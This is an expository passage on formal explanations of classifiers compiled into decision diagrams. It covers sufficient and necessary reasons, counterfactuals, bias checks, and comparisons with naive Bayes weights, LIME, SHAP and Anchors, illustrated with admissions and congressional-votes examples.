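Shih and colleagues tried both kinds of explanation on their votes classifier, whose 630-node diagram outputs yes for a Republican and no for a Democrat. The classifier was 91.0% accurate and outputs yes for 32,256 of the 65,536 possible voting records.

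The classifier correctly labeled a Republican in the data who had voted yes on seven issues and no on nine. This decision has five minimum-cardinality explanations, each with three yes-votes. One consists of the votes on freezing physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador, and crime. If this Republican had voted no instead of yes on the other four issues, the classifier would still have given the same label. This explanation was the most common across all 32,256 positive records. Its three issues are the ones on which the fewest Republicans had voted no.

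The same decision has 30 sufficient reasons, and the two shortest contain nine votes each. One of these two consists of yes-votes on the same three issues and on the right to sue under the Superfund law for toxic waste sites, plus no-votes on the budget resolution, a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons, aid to the Nicaraguan Contras, the MX missile, and duty-free exports. Across all its decisions, the classifier has 506 different sufficient reasons. Each contains at least nine votes, and one contains 13.

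The explanation with three yes-votes relies on the member having voted no on everything else, and some of those no-votes are also evidence that the member is a Republican. A no-vote is as much a choice as a yes-vote, so there is little reason to treat it as a missing feature. The explanation with nine votes better identifies which votes settled the decision. Relabeling each issue so that "present" means the vote more typical of Republicans would make the two explanations agree, and the linear-time algorithm would then find both of the shortest sufficient reasons.

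### The complete reason

A list of 30 reasons is hard to take in, and some decisions have far more. If a classifier outputs yes when at least 11 of 21 features are present, an instance with all 21 has 352,716 sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth therefore join all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or" and call the result the complete reason. A circuit that represents the complete reason can be compact even when the list is long.

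Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, give a rule that builds this circuit in one pass over a diagram. Let v be a node that tests X, let s be the node it leads to for the instance's value of X, and let o be the node for the other value. Then

R(v) = R(s) and (x or R(o)),

where x means that X keeps the value it has in the instance. R is true at the sink for the decision being explained and false at the other sink. In words, the decision must hold on the instance's own branch, and it must also hold on the other branch unless X keeps its value.

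Consider the applicant who has good grades and nothing else, and whom the classifier rejects. Node 9 tests G, and good grades lead to "yes" there, so R is false at node 9. It is also false at nodes 4 and 2, which lead to node 9 when E and F are absent. At node 6 it is "no E", and at node 3 it is "no F or no E". At the root it becomes

no W, and (no F or no E).

The classifier therefore rejected this applicant because they had no work experience and either were not a first-time applicant or had not passed the exam, or both. Multiplying out the brackets gives the two sufficient reasons in the table.

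The complete reason also shows whether two decisions with the same outcome have anything in common. The classifier admits both the applicant with only W and G and the applicant with only F, E and G. Their complete reasons are WG and FEG. These share only G, which is not enough for admission, so the classifier admitted the two applicants for different reasons.

Darwiche and Hirth use the complete reason to give everyday statements an exact meaning. A decision is made "because" of certain feature values if these are its only sufficient reason. The applicant with W, E and G got in because of work experience and good grades. The applicant with all four features has three sufficient reasons, so no such statement is true of that decision. However, this applicant would be admitted even without good grades, because of W, F and E. To check an "even if" statement, one changes the instance to match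 and recomputes the complete reason.

They also prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. If first-time status is protected, the decision on the applicant with all four features is unbiased, because the sufficient reason WG does not contain that feature. The decision on the applicant with only F, E and G is biased. Checking for bias on the circuit takes linear time and does not require listing the reasons.

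### Necessary reasons and counterfactuals

The complete reason for rejecting the applicant with only good grades has two parts, "no W" and "no F or no E", and the rejection stands only as long as both are true. Darwiche and Ji call such minimal parts necessary reasons. Darwiche and Hirth had earlier used the term more narrowly, for a decision's only sufficient reason. Each necessary reason gives a minimal change that reverses the decision. This applicant would be admitted with work experience (W), or by both passing the exam (E) and being a first-time applicant (F).

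With yes-or-no features, there is only one way to make a necessary reason false, and doing so always changes the decision. The shortest necessary reasons then correspond to counterfactual explanations in the strict sense, the nearest instances with the other answer. For this applicant, the shortest such reason is "no W", so the nearest admitted instance is the one with W and G. Some authors count every minimal change as a counterfactual, including the two-feature change here.

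Finding the shortest necessary reasons is much easier than finding the shortest sufficient ones. One pass over the circuit gives the shortest length. A single value of the instance has length 1, an "or" adds the lengths of its inputs, and an "and" takes the smallest. Adding the lengths is correct because the inputs of an "or" share no features. Listing all the necessary reasons of the shortest length takes time proportional to their number times the size of the circuit. The same method does not work for sufficient reasons, because they must include values from every input of an "and", and these inputs may share features.

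Darwiche and Ji tested both searches on five diagrams compiled from Bayesian networks with 22 to 46 features. The largest diagram had about 3.7 million nodes. They explained 1,000 random instances for each diagram, with a limit of 60 seconds per instance. Finding the shortest necessary reasons took less than 0.03 seconds on average for every diagram. Finding the shortest sufficient reasons took less than 0.05 seconds on average for four of them. For the fifth, it took 4 seconds on average and ran out of time on seven instances, even though the diagram had only 14,468 nodes, so the difficulty of the search depends on more than the diagram's size.

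Boumazouza and colleagues compute counterfactuals differently, using the logical formula into which they convert the diagram. For a rejected instance, they combine this formula, which must hold, with one optional condition for each feature value. Because the classifier answers no for this instance, the conditions together contradict the formula. A solver finds the minimal sets of conditions to drop so that the remaining ones are consistent with a yes, and each of these sets is a counterfactual.

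With 10 features, an instance had 23 counterfactuals on average, and finding them took about 2 milliseconds. With 20 features, the search took 1.8 seconds. With 25 features, there were 364 counterfactuals and the search took 109 seconds per instance, not counting the one-time conversion. Darwiche and Ji also listed all the necessary reasons, which are the same minimal changes. This took less than a second on average for each of their five diagrams, although 19 of the 5,000 searches ran out of time. The classifiers and computers were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the time comes from searching with a formula instead of the diagram.

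Counterfactuals also connect single decisions to the whole classifier. Bassan and colleagues prove that a set of features is sufficient for all decisions exactly when it shares a feature with every counterfactual of every instance.

### More than two values and classes

Necessary reasons become less precise when a feature has several values, because some changes to the feature may not change the decision. Zhang and Darwiche illustrate this with a Bayesian network that diagnoses a disease as type 0, 1 or 2. Its features are a CT scan (positive or negative), heart rate (low, normal or high) and blood pressure (low, normal or high). The patient in the example has high blood pressure, a positive scan and a normal heart rate, and the classifier diagnoses type 2.

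The complete reason is "blood pressure is high, and heart rate is normal or the scan is positive". This suggests that high blood pressure is essential, but with low blood pressure the diagnosis would still be type 2. Zhang and Darwiche therefore also compute a general reason, which may group several values of a feature together. It yields two general sufficient reasons:

- blood pressure is low or high, and heart rate is normal or high;
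- blood pressure is high and the scan is positive.

It also yields two general necessary reasons. The first is that blood pressure is low or high, and the second is that the scan is positive or heart rate is normal or high. Violating either one changes the diagnosis, so changing blood pressure to normal would be enough to change it.

With three classes, a user may also want to know why the diagnosis was not a particular other type. For type 0, the method computes the general reason for "not type 0", which covers types 1 and 2 together. Normal blood pressure alone would change this patient's diagnosis to type 1. Three combinations of changes would lead to type 0: normal blood pressure with a negative scan, a low heart rate with a negative scan, or a low heart rate with low or normal blood pressure.

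### Finding reasons without a diagram

For a naive Bayes classifier, the weights alone are enough to find a sufficient reason quickly. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) uses this to argue against compilation, since the diagram may be exponentially large, while finding a reason from the weights takes little more than sorting a list.

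To explain a yes, the method computes, for each feature, how much the log-odds would fall if that feature took its least favorable value. A set of features is sufficient if the decision survives when all the features outside the set take their least favorable values at once. This happens when the possible losses outside the set add up to no more than the instance's margin above the threshold. Equivalently, the possible losses inside the set must add up to at least the total of all possible losses minus the margin.

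The applicant with all four features has log-odds of 5.825, and the possible losses are 5.567 for G, 5.375 for W, 2.234 for F and 1.329 for E. These total 14.505, so the losses of the features in a sufficient set must add up to at least 14.505 − 5.825 = 8.680. This is the threshold of the weighted sum in the first section, because every feature here has its favorable value.

The method takes features in descending order of loss until their losses add up to the required amount. G alone gives 5.567, which is too little, but adding W brings the sum to 10.942, so WG is a smallest sufficient reason. This method always finds a smallest set because every feature counts equally towards the set's size, and exchanging a feature in any smallest set for one with a larger loss keeps the size the same and cannot lower the sum. Sorting takes the most time, so the total time is proportional to n log n for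 n features.

To list the other reasons, the method goes back and leaves out features it had taken, still in descending order:

1. With G but without W, adding F gives 7.801 and adding E gives 9.130. This is enough, so FEG is a reason.
2. With G but without W and F, the most it can reach is 6.896, so it does not follow this branch.
3. Without G, the features W, F and E give 8.938, so WFE is a reason.
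4. Without G, and without either W or F, the rest cannot reach 8.680, and the search ends.

Every set found this way is minimal, because the last feature added has the smallest loss in the set and the sum was too low without it. Removing any other feature would lower the sum at least as much. The method enters a branch only if the remaining losses can still bring the sum up to the required amount, so finding each new reason takes at most log-linear time, which is a case of polynomial delay. Finding all the reasons can still take exponential time when there are exponentially many.

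The losses also give counterfactuals, at least for yes-or-no features. A set of changes reverses the decision if its losses add up to more than the margin of 5.825. No single change is enough, but changing any pair of features except F and E is, so this applicant has five minimal counterfactuals.

### The experiments against compilation

Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 public datasets and explained 94,174 instances, listing up to a million sufficient reasons for each. An instance had about 29,200 reasons on average, and some reached the limit of a million. Listing the reasons took 0.23 seconds on average and at most 12 seconds.

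They compared this with STEP, a program from Shih and colleagues' research group. STEP compiles a classifier into a sentential decision diagram, a more compact relative of the OBDD, and then lists the reasons from that diagram. Because STEP accepts only yes-or-no features, they replaced each feature with one yes-or-no variable per value and retrained the classifiers. With limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory, STEP compiled nine of the 37 classifiers. It ran out of memory on 19 and out of time on the other nine.

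The nine it did compile took between 1 and 4,300 seconds each, or about 50 seconds per instance when spread over all the instances in a dataset. Listing all the reasons from a finished diagram then took 0.39 seconds. Even without counting compilation, STEP was 4 to 20 times slower than the new method on every instance.

The 28 failures are weaker evidence about the 2003 algorithm. Replacing a feature with several variables makes the compilation problem larger and, as Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge, conflicts with the independence assumption, because the variables for one feature exclude each other. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm avoids both problems by handling features with several values directly. It is unknown how many of the 37 classifiers it could have compiled.

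### What still justifies a diagram

Compiling a naive Bayes classifier into a diagram does not save time if the diagram is used only to find sufficient reasons. The usual defense of compilation is that one diagram can answer many questions, but STEP was slower even when its diagram was already built, so explaining more instances would never make up for the time spent compiling. The objection therefore holds for one of the two uses that Shih and colleagues proposed for their diagrams in 2018. It does not apply to Chan and Darwiche's original purpose of comparing classifiers.

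Even for questions about single instances, which form is better depends on the question. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) found in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that a linear model makes it easier to find a smallest sufficient reason, while a decision diagram makes it easier to count the positively classified completions of a partial instance.

Counting completions is useful when a decision is still open. Suppose a university knows that an applicant has work experience and is applying for the first time, but has not yet seen the exam result or the grades. This applicant is at node 4 of the diagram, where three of the four completions lead to a yes. If there were forty features and twenty were unknown, checking every completion would mean classifying about a million instances per applicant. On a diagram that tests the known features first, one pass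 counts the completions that lead to a yes from every node, and the university can then look up the count for each applicant.

A university with a naive Bayes classifier can use the weights to find reasons for individual decisions, and keep the diagram to count completions and check rules that should hold for everyone. If the classifier instead makes grades depend on work experience, each feature no longer has a fixed loss, so the greedy method does not apply. A compiled circuit can still be used to find sufficient reasons for such a classifier.

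## In what sense the diagram explains the classifier

A compiled diagram is faithful to the classifier because it gives the same answer on every instance. That alone does not make it an explanation, since a copy of a computer program is just as faithful and few people would call it one. Chubarian and colleagues consider defining explanation an old and difficult problem in the philosophy of science, and they accept that the relevant type of explanation depends on the application. For a compiled diagram, the relevant type depends above all on whether the user is a person or another program.

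### Two arguments for the diagram

Chubarian and Turán give two arguments for regarding OBDDs as interpretable. Both are informal, as they acknowledge, because interpretability has no agreed definition. One is that a person can evaluate the diagram by hand, which they call simulatability. The other is that a larger system can reason with the diagram as one of its components, which they call "reason-ableness". Written out as premises, the case is roughly this:

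1. A representation explains a classifier to a person who can use it to work out any of the classifier's answers.
2. A person can do this with an OBDD, by following one path from the root to a sink.
3. A representation explains a classifier to a program that can use it to answer questions about the classifier efficiently.
4. A program can do this with an OBDD.

Premise 2 is true even of large diagrams. The votes classifier compiles into 630 nodes, but no path tests more than 16 votes. However, the premise is also true of the original classifier. With the point system for admissions, a person adds up at most four small numbers and checks whether the total reaches four. Chubarian and Turán count Bayesian network classifiers among the models that are harder to evaluate than an OBDD. This is clearly right for networks with hidden variables, but for naive Bayes there is little difference in difficulty.

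Premise 1 is doubtful, because someone can apply a rule without knowing what it implies. An admissions officer could follow the diagram for years, one applicant at a time, without noticing that nobody gets in without work experience or good grades.

Premise 4 holds for most of the questions about whole classifiers discussed earlier, but not all. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) considers whether a chosen set of features can ever guarantee a yes, whatever values the other features take. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this for every OBDD, or for every decision tree. It is easy to decide for naive Bayes, by giving the chosen features their most favorable values and the others their least favorable, then checking whether the total still produces a yes.

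Premise 3 uses the word "explain" loosely, since it describes a useful data structure. Chubarian and colleagues rely on this sense when they call the diagram a global explanation. One use appears in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024), which considers ensembles, groups of classifiers that decide by majority vote. If ℓ classifiers are OBDDs of size at most m in the same feature order, a program can build a single OBDD of size at most m^ℓ for the vote. This is feasible for two or three small diagrams, and the program can then analyze the vote like any other classifier.

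A program can also use the diagram to produce short statements. The same paper gives a polynomial-time method that starts from any path to "yes" and drops its tests one at a time, as long as the remaining ones still guarantee a "yes". In the diagram compiled earlier, one path has W present, F present, E absent and G present. Dropping the tests on F and E leaves "anyone with work experience and good grades gets in", which a reader can understand without seeing the diagram.

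### What a person can see in a diagram

Small diagrams can be readable as a whole. With the feature order G, W, F, E, the admissions classifier has five decision nodes:

| Node | Tests | If present, go to | If absent, go to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G, grades | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | W, work experience | yes | 4 |
| 3 | W, work experience | 4 | no |
| 4 | F, first-time applicant | 5 | no |
| 5 | E, entrance exam | yes | no |

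Applicants with both good grades and work experience get in, and applicants with neither do not. Those with exactly one of the two reach node 4, where they get in only if they are first-time applicants who passed the exam. Most people could probably work this out from a drawing of the diagram in a minute or two, and it fully describes how the classifier behaves.

Nobody could do this with 630 nodes. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at a time. A defender of compilation has a good reply, that people need to read only the answers to their questions, but whoever makes it gives up the claim that the diagram itself explains the classifier to them.

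User studies offer only indirect evidence. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees and two kinds of rules. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), tables did best on accuracy, response time, users' confidence in their answers, and ease of use. *RuleMatrix* (2018) notes that other studies disagree, and finds no consensus that trees are the best way to present rules. A full decision table for admissions has only 16 rows, so it may well suit people better than the diagram, but a table for the votes classifier, which has 16 features, would have 65,536 rows.

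Other studies suggest that people can use small trees. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about a tree that approximated a diabetes risk model, and 91% got one of the questions right. Participants in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) worked faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a neural network, and rated both as easier to use and interpret.

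Lay users may want to see only part of a decision tree. In the interviews behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, one participant called the tree "the most logical one". Another found it "more like a program in process", although it had only two features and two layers. A third, looking at house prices, wanted to see only where their own house was on its branch. For such users, a path through an OBDD would be as useful as a path through a tree.

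None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, tested a diagram compiled from a naive Bayes classifier. Results on trees may not carry over, because merging nodes could make a diagram easier or harder to read. The diagram gets smaller, but a reader who looks at node 4 cannot tell whether the applicant has good grades or work experience. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) lists several proposals to use decision diagrams as an alternative to trees, going back to 1989 and including one by Mues and others in 2004.

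### Compared with a decision tree

Chubarian and Turán say that even decision trees are harder to evaluate than OBDDs. The fixed feature order of an OBDD matters for a device that receives the features one by one, but it makes hardly any difference to a person who can see the whole application at once.

Trees also represent the whole function, and a program can analyze them efficiently. To count the positive instances of a tree with n yes-or-no features, it adds 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ for every "yes" leaf at depth d. To test whether two trees are equivalent, it checks every pair of leaves, one from each tree, with opposite answers. The trees differ exactly when the same instance can reach both leaves of some pair, which is possible if the two paths do not require different values of any feature. Both procedures take polynomial time in the size of the trees.

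The advantages of the OBDD are that it has a canonical form and can share parts that a decision tree must repeat. The smallest decision tree for the admissions classifier has seven tests, while the diagram above has five, because the tree must repeat the tests of F and E for applicants with only good grades and for those with only work experience. For large functions the difference in size can be exponential, although for some functions the tree is smaller.

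A path in either form can mislead a reader about the reasons for a decision because it may include tests that do not matter. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, show that this is sometimes unavoidable. Their example is a classifier that answers yes when at least one of m features is present. Whatever order a tree tests the features in, one path has m tests, with the first m − 1 features absent and the last one present, even though the last feature alone guarantees a yes.

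Redundant tests are also common in practice. In published trees from programs that search for optimal sparse trees, Izza and colleagues found redundant tests on 55% to 75% of the paths. On one path with five tests, two were enough. Trees without redundancy exist, but only for a narrow class of functions that is unlikely to come up in practice.

OBDDs have the same problem. The OBDD for "at least one of m features" is a chain of m nodes, and its longest paths test all of them. In the admissions diagram, six of the eight paths contain at least one redundant test. The applicant who lacks only work experience takes the path "G present, W absent, F present, E present". It would be odd to explain this applicant's admission partly by their lack of work experience.

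Fortunately, a program can remove redundant tests quickly. Huang and colleagues give a method that works on trees, OBDDs and several related forms. For this applicant, it runs as follows:

1. Keep all the feature values fixed at first, so that only one path is open.
2. Free W by opening both of its edges. Every open path still ends in "yes", so W stays free.
3. Free F as well. Now an open path leads from node 4 to "no", so F has to be fixed again.
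4. Freeing E or G also opens a path to "no", so both stay fixed.

The remaining values F, E and G are a sufficient reason. Each step is a search through the graph, so the procedure takes polynomial time. An OBDD therefore has no advantage over a tree of similar size as a source of reasons for single decisions.

### Compared with LIME, SHAP and Anchors

The best-known methods for explaining single decisions work with any classifier, without examining its internals. LIME generates instances near the one being explained and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on them. Anchors searches for a few feature values that usually lead to the same decision, and SHAP divides the classifier's output among the features. Huang and colleagues call all three heuristic, meaning they have no formal guarantees.

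LIME's simple model can be a decision tree. Shih and colleagues give the example of one learned from instances similar to a rejected loan applicant. Such a tree may be wrong about the classifier, even near the applicant, and it is not meant to describe distant instances. A tree that is itself the classifier is exact everywhere. The diabetes-risk tree in the user study was an intermediate case because it approximated a random forest (a large collection of trees) on all instances.

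An anchor is a weaker version of a sufficient reason. Its precision is the probability that a random instance with the anchor's feature values gets the same decision, while a sufficient reason always has a precision of 100%. Shih and colleagues connect this precision to Darwiche and Choi's same-decision probability (2010), the probability that the current decision will stay the same after the remaining features become known.

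A diagram makes it unnecessary to estimate precision by sampling. For example, "has work experience" is an anchor for admission. A counting pass shows that the classifier admits five of the eight instances with work experience, so the anchor's precision is 62.5% if all instances are equally likely. Under the input distribution, a probability pass for each class gives a precision of 81.4%.

SHAP averages how much the output changes when a feature's value becomes known, over all possible orders of revealing the values. For an additive model, this gives the feature's contribution minus its average contribution. The log-odds of a naive Bayes classifier are additive, so SHAP returns each weight of evidence minus its average. For the applicant with all four features, the values are 3.52 for grades, 3.45 for work experience, 1.45 for being a first-time applicant and 1.03 for the exam. These values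 are exact, but like the weights, they do not show which combinations of features are enough for the decision.

One can also apply SHAP to the yes-or-no decision. If all instances are equally likely, work experience and grades each get 0.198 for this applicant, and first-time status and the exam each get 0.115. The values within each pair are equal, as they should be, because the two features are interchangeable. But a reader still cannot tell from these values that three features are always enough.

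### When an explanation rules something out

At a minimum, we should learn more about the classifier from an explanation than from the decision alone. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns this requirement into a definition. Suppose we know the classifier belongs to some class of functions. The decision on one instance rules out part of the class, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability over random samples of instances, it rules out some combination of answers on the sample that the decision alone would permit.

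By this standard, many explanations fail when the class is rich enough. If the classifier can be a decision tree of any depth, SHAP values are uninformative, and so are anchors with precision below 100%. Both become informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth. Collecting more explanations does not help, since the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

Anchors with perfect precision are informative even for trees of unlimited depth, and so are counterfactuals that are certain to be the nearest instance with the other answer. Both guarantee the decision throughout a region. They correspond to the sufficient reasons and shortest changes that a compiled diagram provides exactly. Practical search methods usually cannot guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest.

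However, the theorems are about real-valued features, and the negative ones depend on this. A deep tree can change its answer in regions so small that they miss every instance in a sample, which is impossible with yes-or-no features. We can count what different statements rule out in the admissions example if we know nothing about the classifier except that it has four such features:

| What we know | Functions that remain |
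|---|---|
| nothing | 65,536 |
| the applicant with W and G gets in | 32,768 |
| that, and five of the eight instances with W are positive | 8,960 |
| everyone with W and G gets in | 4,096 |
| the complete diagram | 1 |

The imperfect anchor in the third row rules out many functions here, but it determines the decision only for the applicant's own instance. The sufficient reason in the fourth row determines it for three more. With thirty features, a sample would cover so little of the instance space that we could infer almost nothing about the space from an imperfect anchor, much as in the real-valued case.

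Günther and colleagues hold that a useful explanation must be informative, but that this is not enough. The compiled diagram is as informative as possible, but it may still be unreadable.

### A few features instead of the whole function

One way to make a global explanation readable is to limit its size and accept some error. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* does this with a small set of features, whose relevance is the probability that two random instances get the same decision if they agree on those features. For the admissions classifier with all instances equally likely, the best pair is W and G, with a relevance of 81.25%. Two applicants who both have W and G always get the same decision, as do two who have neither. If two random applicants have only W, or both have only G, they get the same decision 62.5% of the time.

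The algorithm only needs to query the classifier. With high probability, it finds a set of features whose relevance is within a chosen margin of the best possible for its size. In tests on neural networks trained on nine datasets, with sets of one to five features, it found the best set in 246 of 270 runs. A simpler method that adds one feature at a time found it in 211 runs. The simpler method can miss features that matter only in combination, as F and E do in the admissions example.

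Describing a classifier by a few features loses considerable information. For a network that classifies tic-tac-toe boards, the best three features are whether x holds the center and two of the corners. Two boards that agree on all three still get different answers 32.6% of the time. A set of features also does not show which values lead to a yes. Chan and Darwiche's naive Bayes classifier for the same dataset compiles into an exact diagram of 58 nodes, which is too large to take in at a glance but fits on a page.

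The method's guarantee holds only if the features are independent, so it does not cover the input distribution of a naive Bayes classifier. The paper leaves the extension to Bayesian networks for future work. The method is also slow, taking between 4 and 41 minutes to find five features on datasets with 8 to 20 features.

### Objections to the word "explanation"

Anyone can read the weights of a naive Bayes classifier, but the weights do not make it easy to see what is true of all instances, as the admissions example showed. If an explanation is supposed to make such facts accessible, the classifier still needs one, and the diagram helps provide it.

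The diagram also changes with the feature order. In the order E, F, W, G, the root tests the entrance exam, which has the smallest coefficient. A reader used to decision trees might wrongly assume that the first test is the most important. Whoever chooses the order could even use it to draw attention away from a feature. Sufficient reasons, counts and the set of relevant features do not depend on the order, so they are safer to report than the diagram's shape.

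Compilation also discards the probability. The applicant with all four features has a .9971 probability of admission, and the one who lacks only good grades has .5642, but the diagram outputs yes for both. One can keep the original classifier and compute the probability when needed, or compile the classifier again with a different threshold. With a threshold of .90, it admits exactly those with both W and G, so the two diagrams together separate the clear admissions from the close ones. The loss matters less for naive Bayes because its probabilities tend to be too extreme.

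A more serious difficulty is that an exact diagram treats impossible instances the same as possible ones. Suppose everyone with good grades passes the exam. F and G would then be enough for admission in practice, but the sufficient reason for an applicant without work experience would still be FEG. E would still be needed to rule out first-time applicants who have good grades but failed the exam, even though no such applicants exist.

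If we know which instances are impossible, we can express this constraint as a second diagram and combine it with the first in one operation, so that every impossible instance counts as a yes. F and G then become a sufficient reason. Someone has to supply the constraint, because a naive Bayes classifier with no zero probabilities treats every instance as possible. Huang and colleagues point out a common case in which the constraint is known. When several yes-or-no variables represent one feature that has several values, a program must treat them as a group for its explanations to be sound. An ODD does not need such variables.

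Finally, the diagram explains only the classifier. It correctly shows that the rejected applicant with good grades and nothing else would be admitted with work experience. It does not show whether a job would make this applicant a better student, because the classifier's probabilities record only how often each class has each feature. The diagram also does not explain where these probabilities came from. If they come from the past decisions of a committee that favored applicants with jobs, the classifier may have learned that preference, and the diagram will reproduce it exactly. This is useful to someone auditing the classifier, because an explanation that corrected the classifier's mistakes would hide them.
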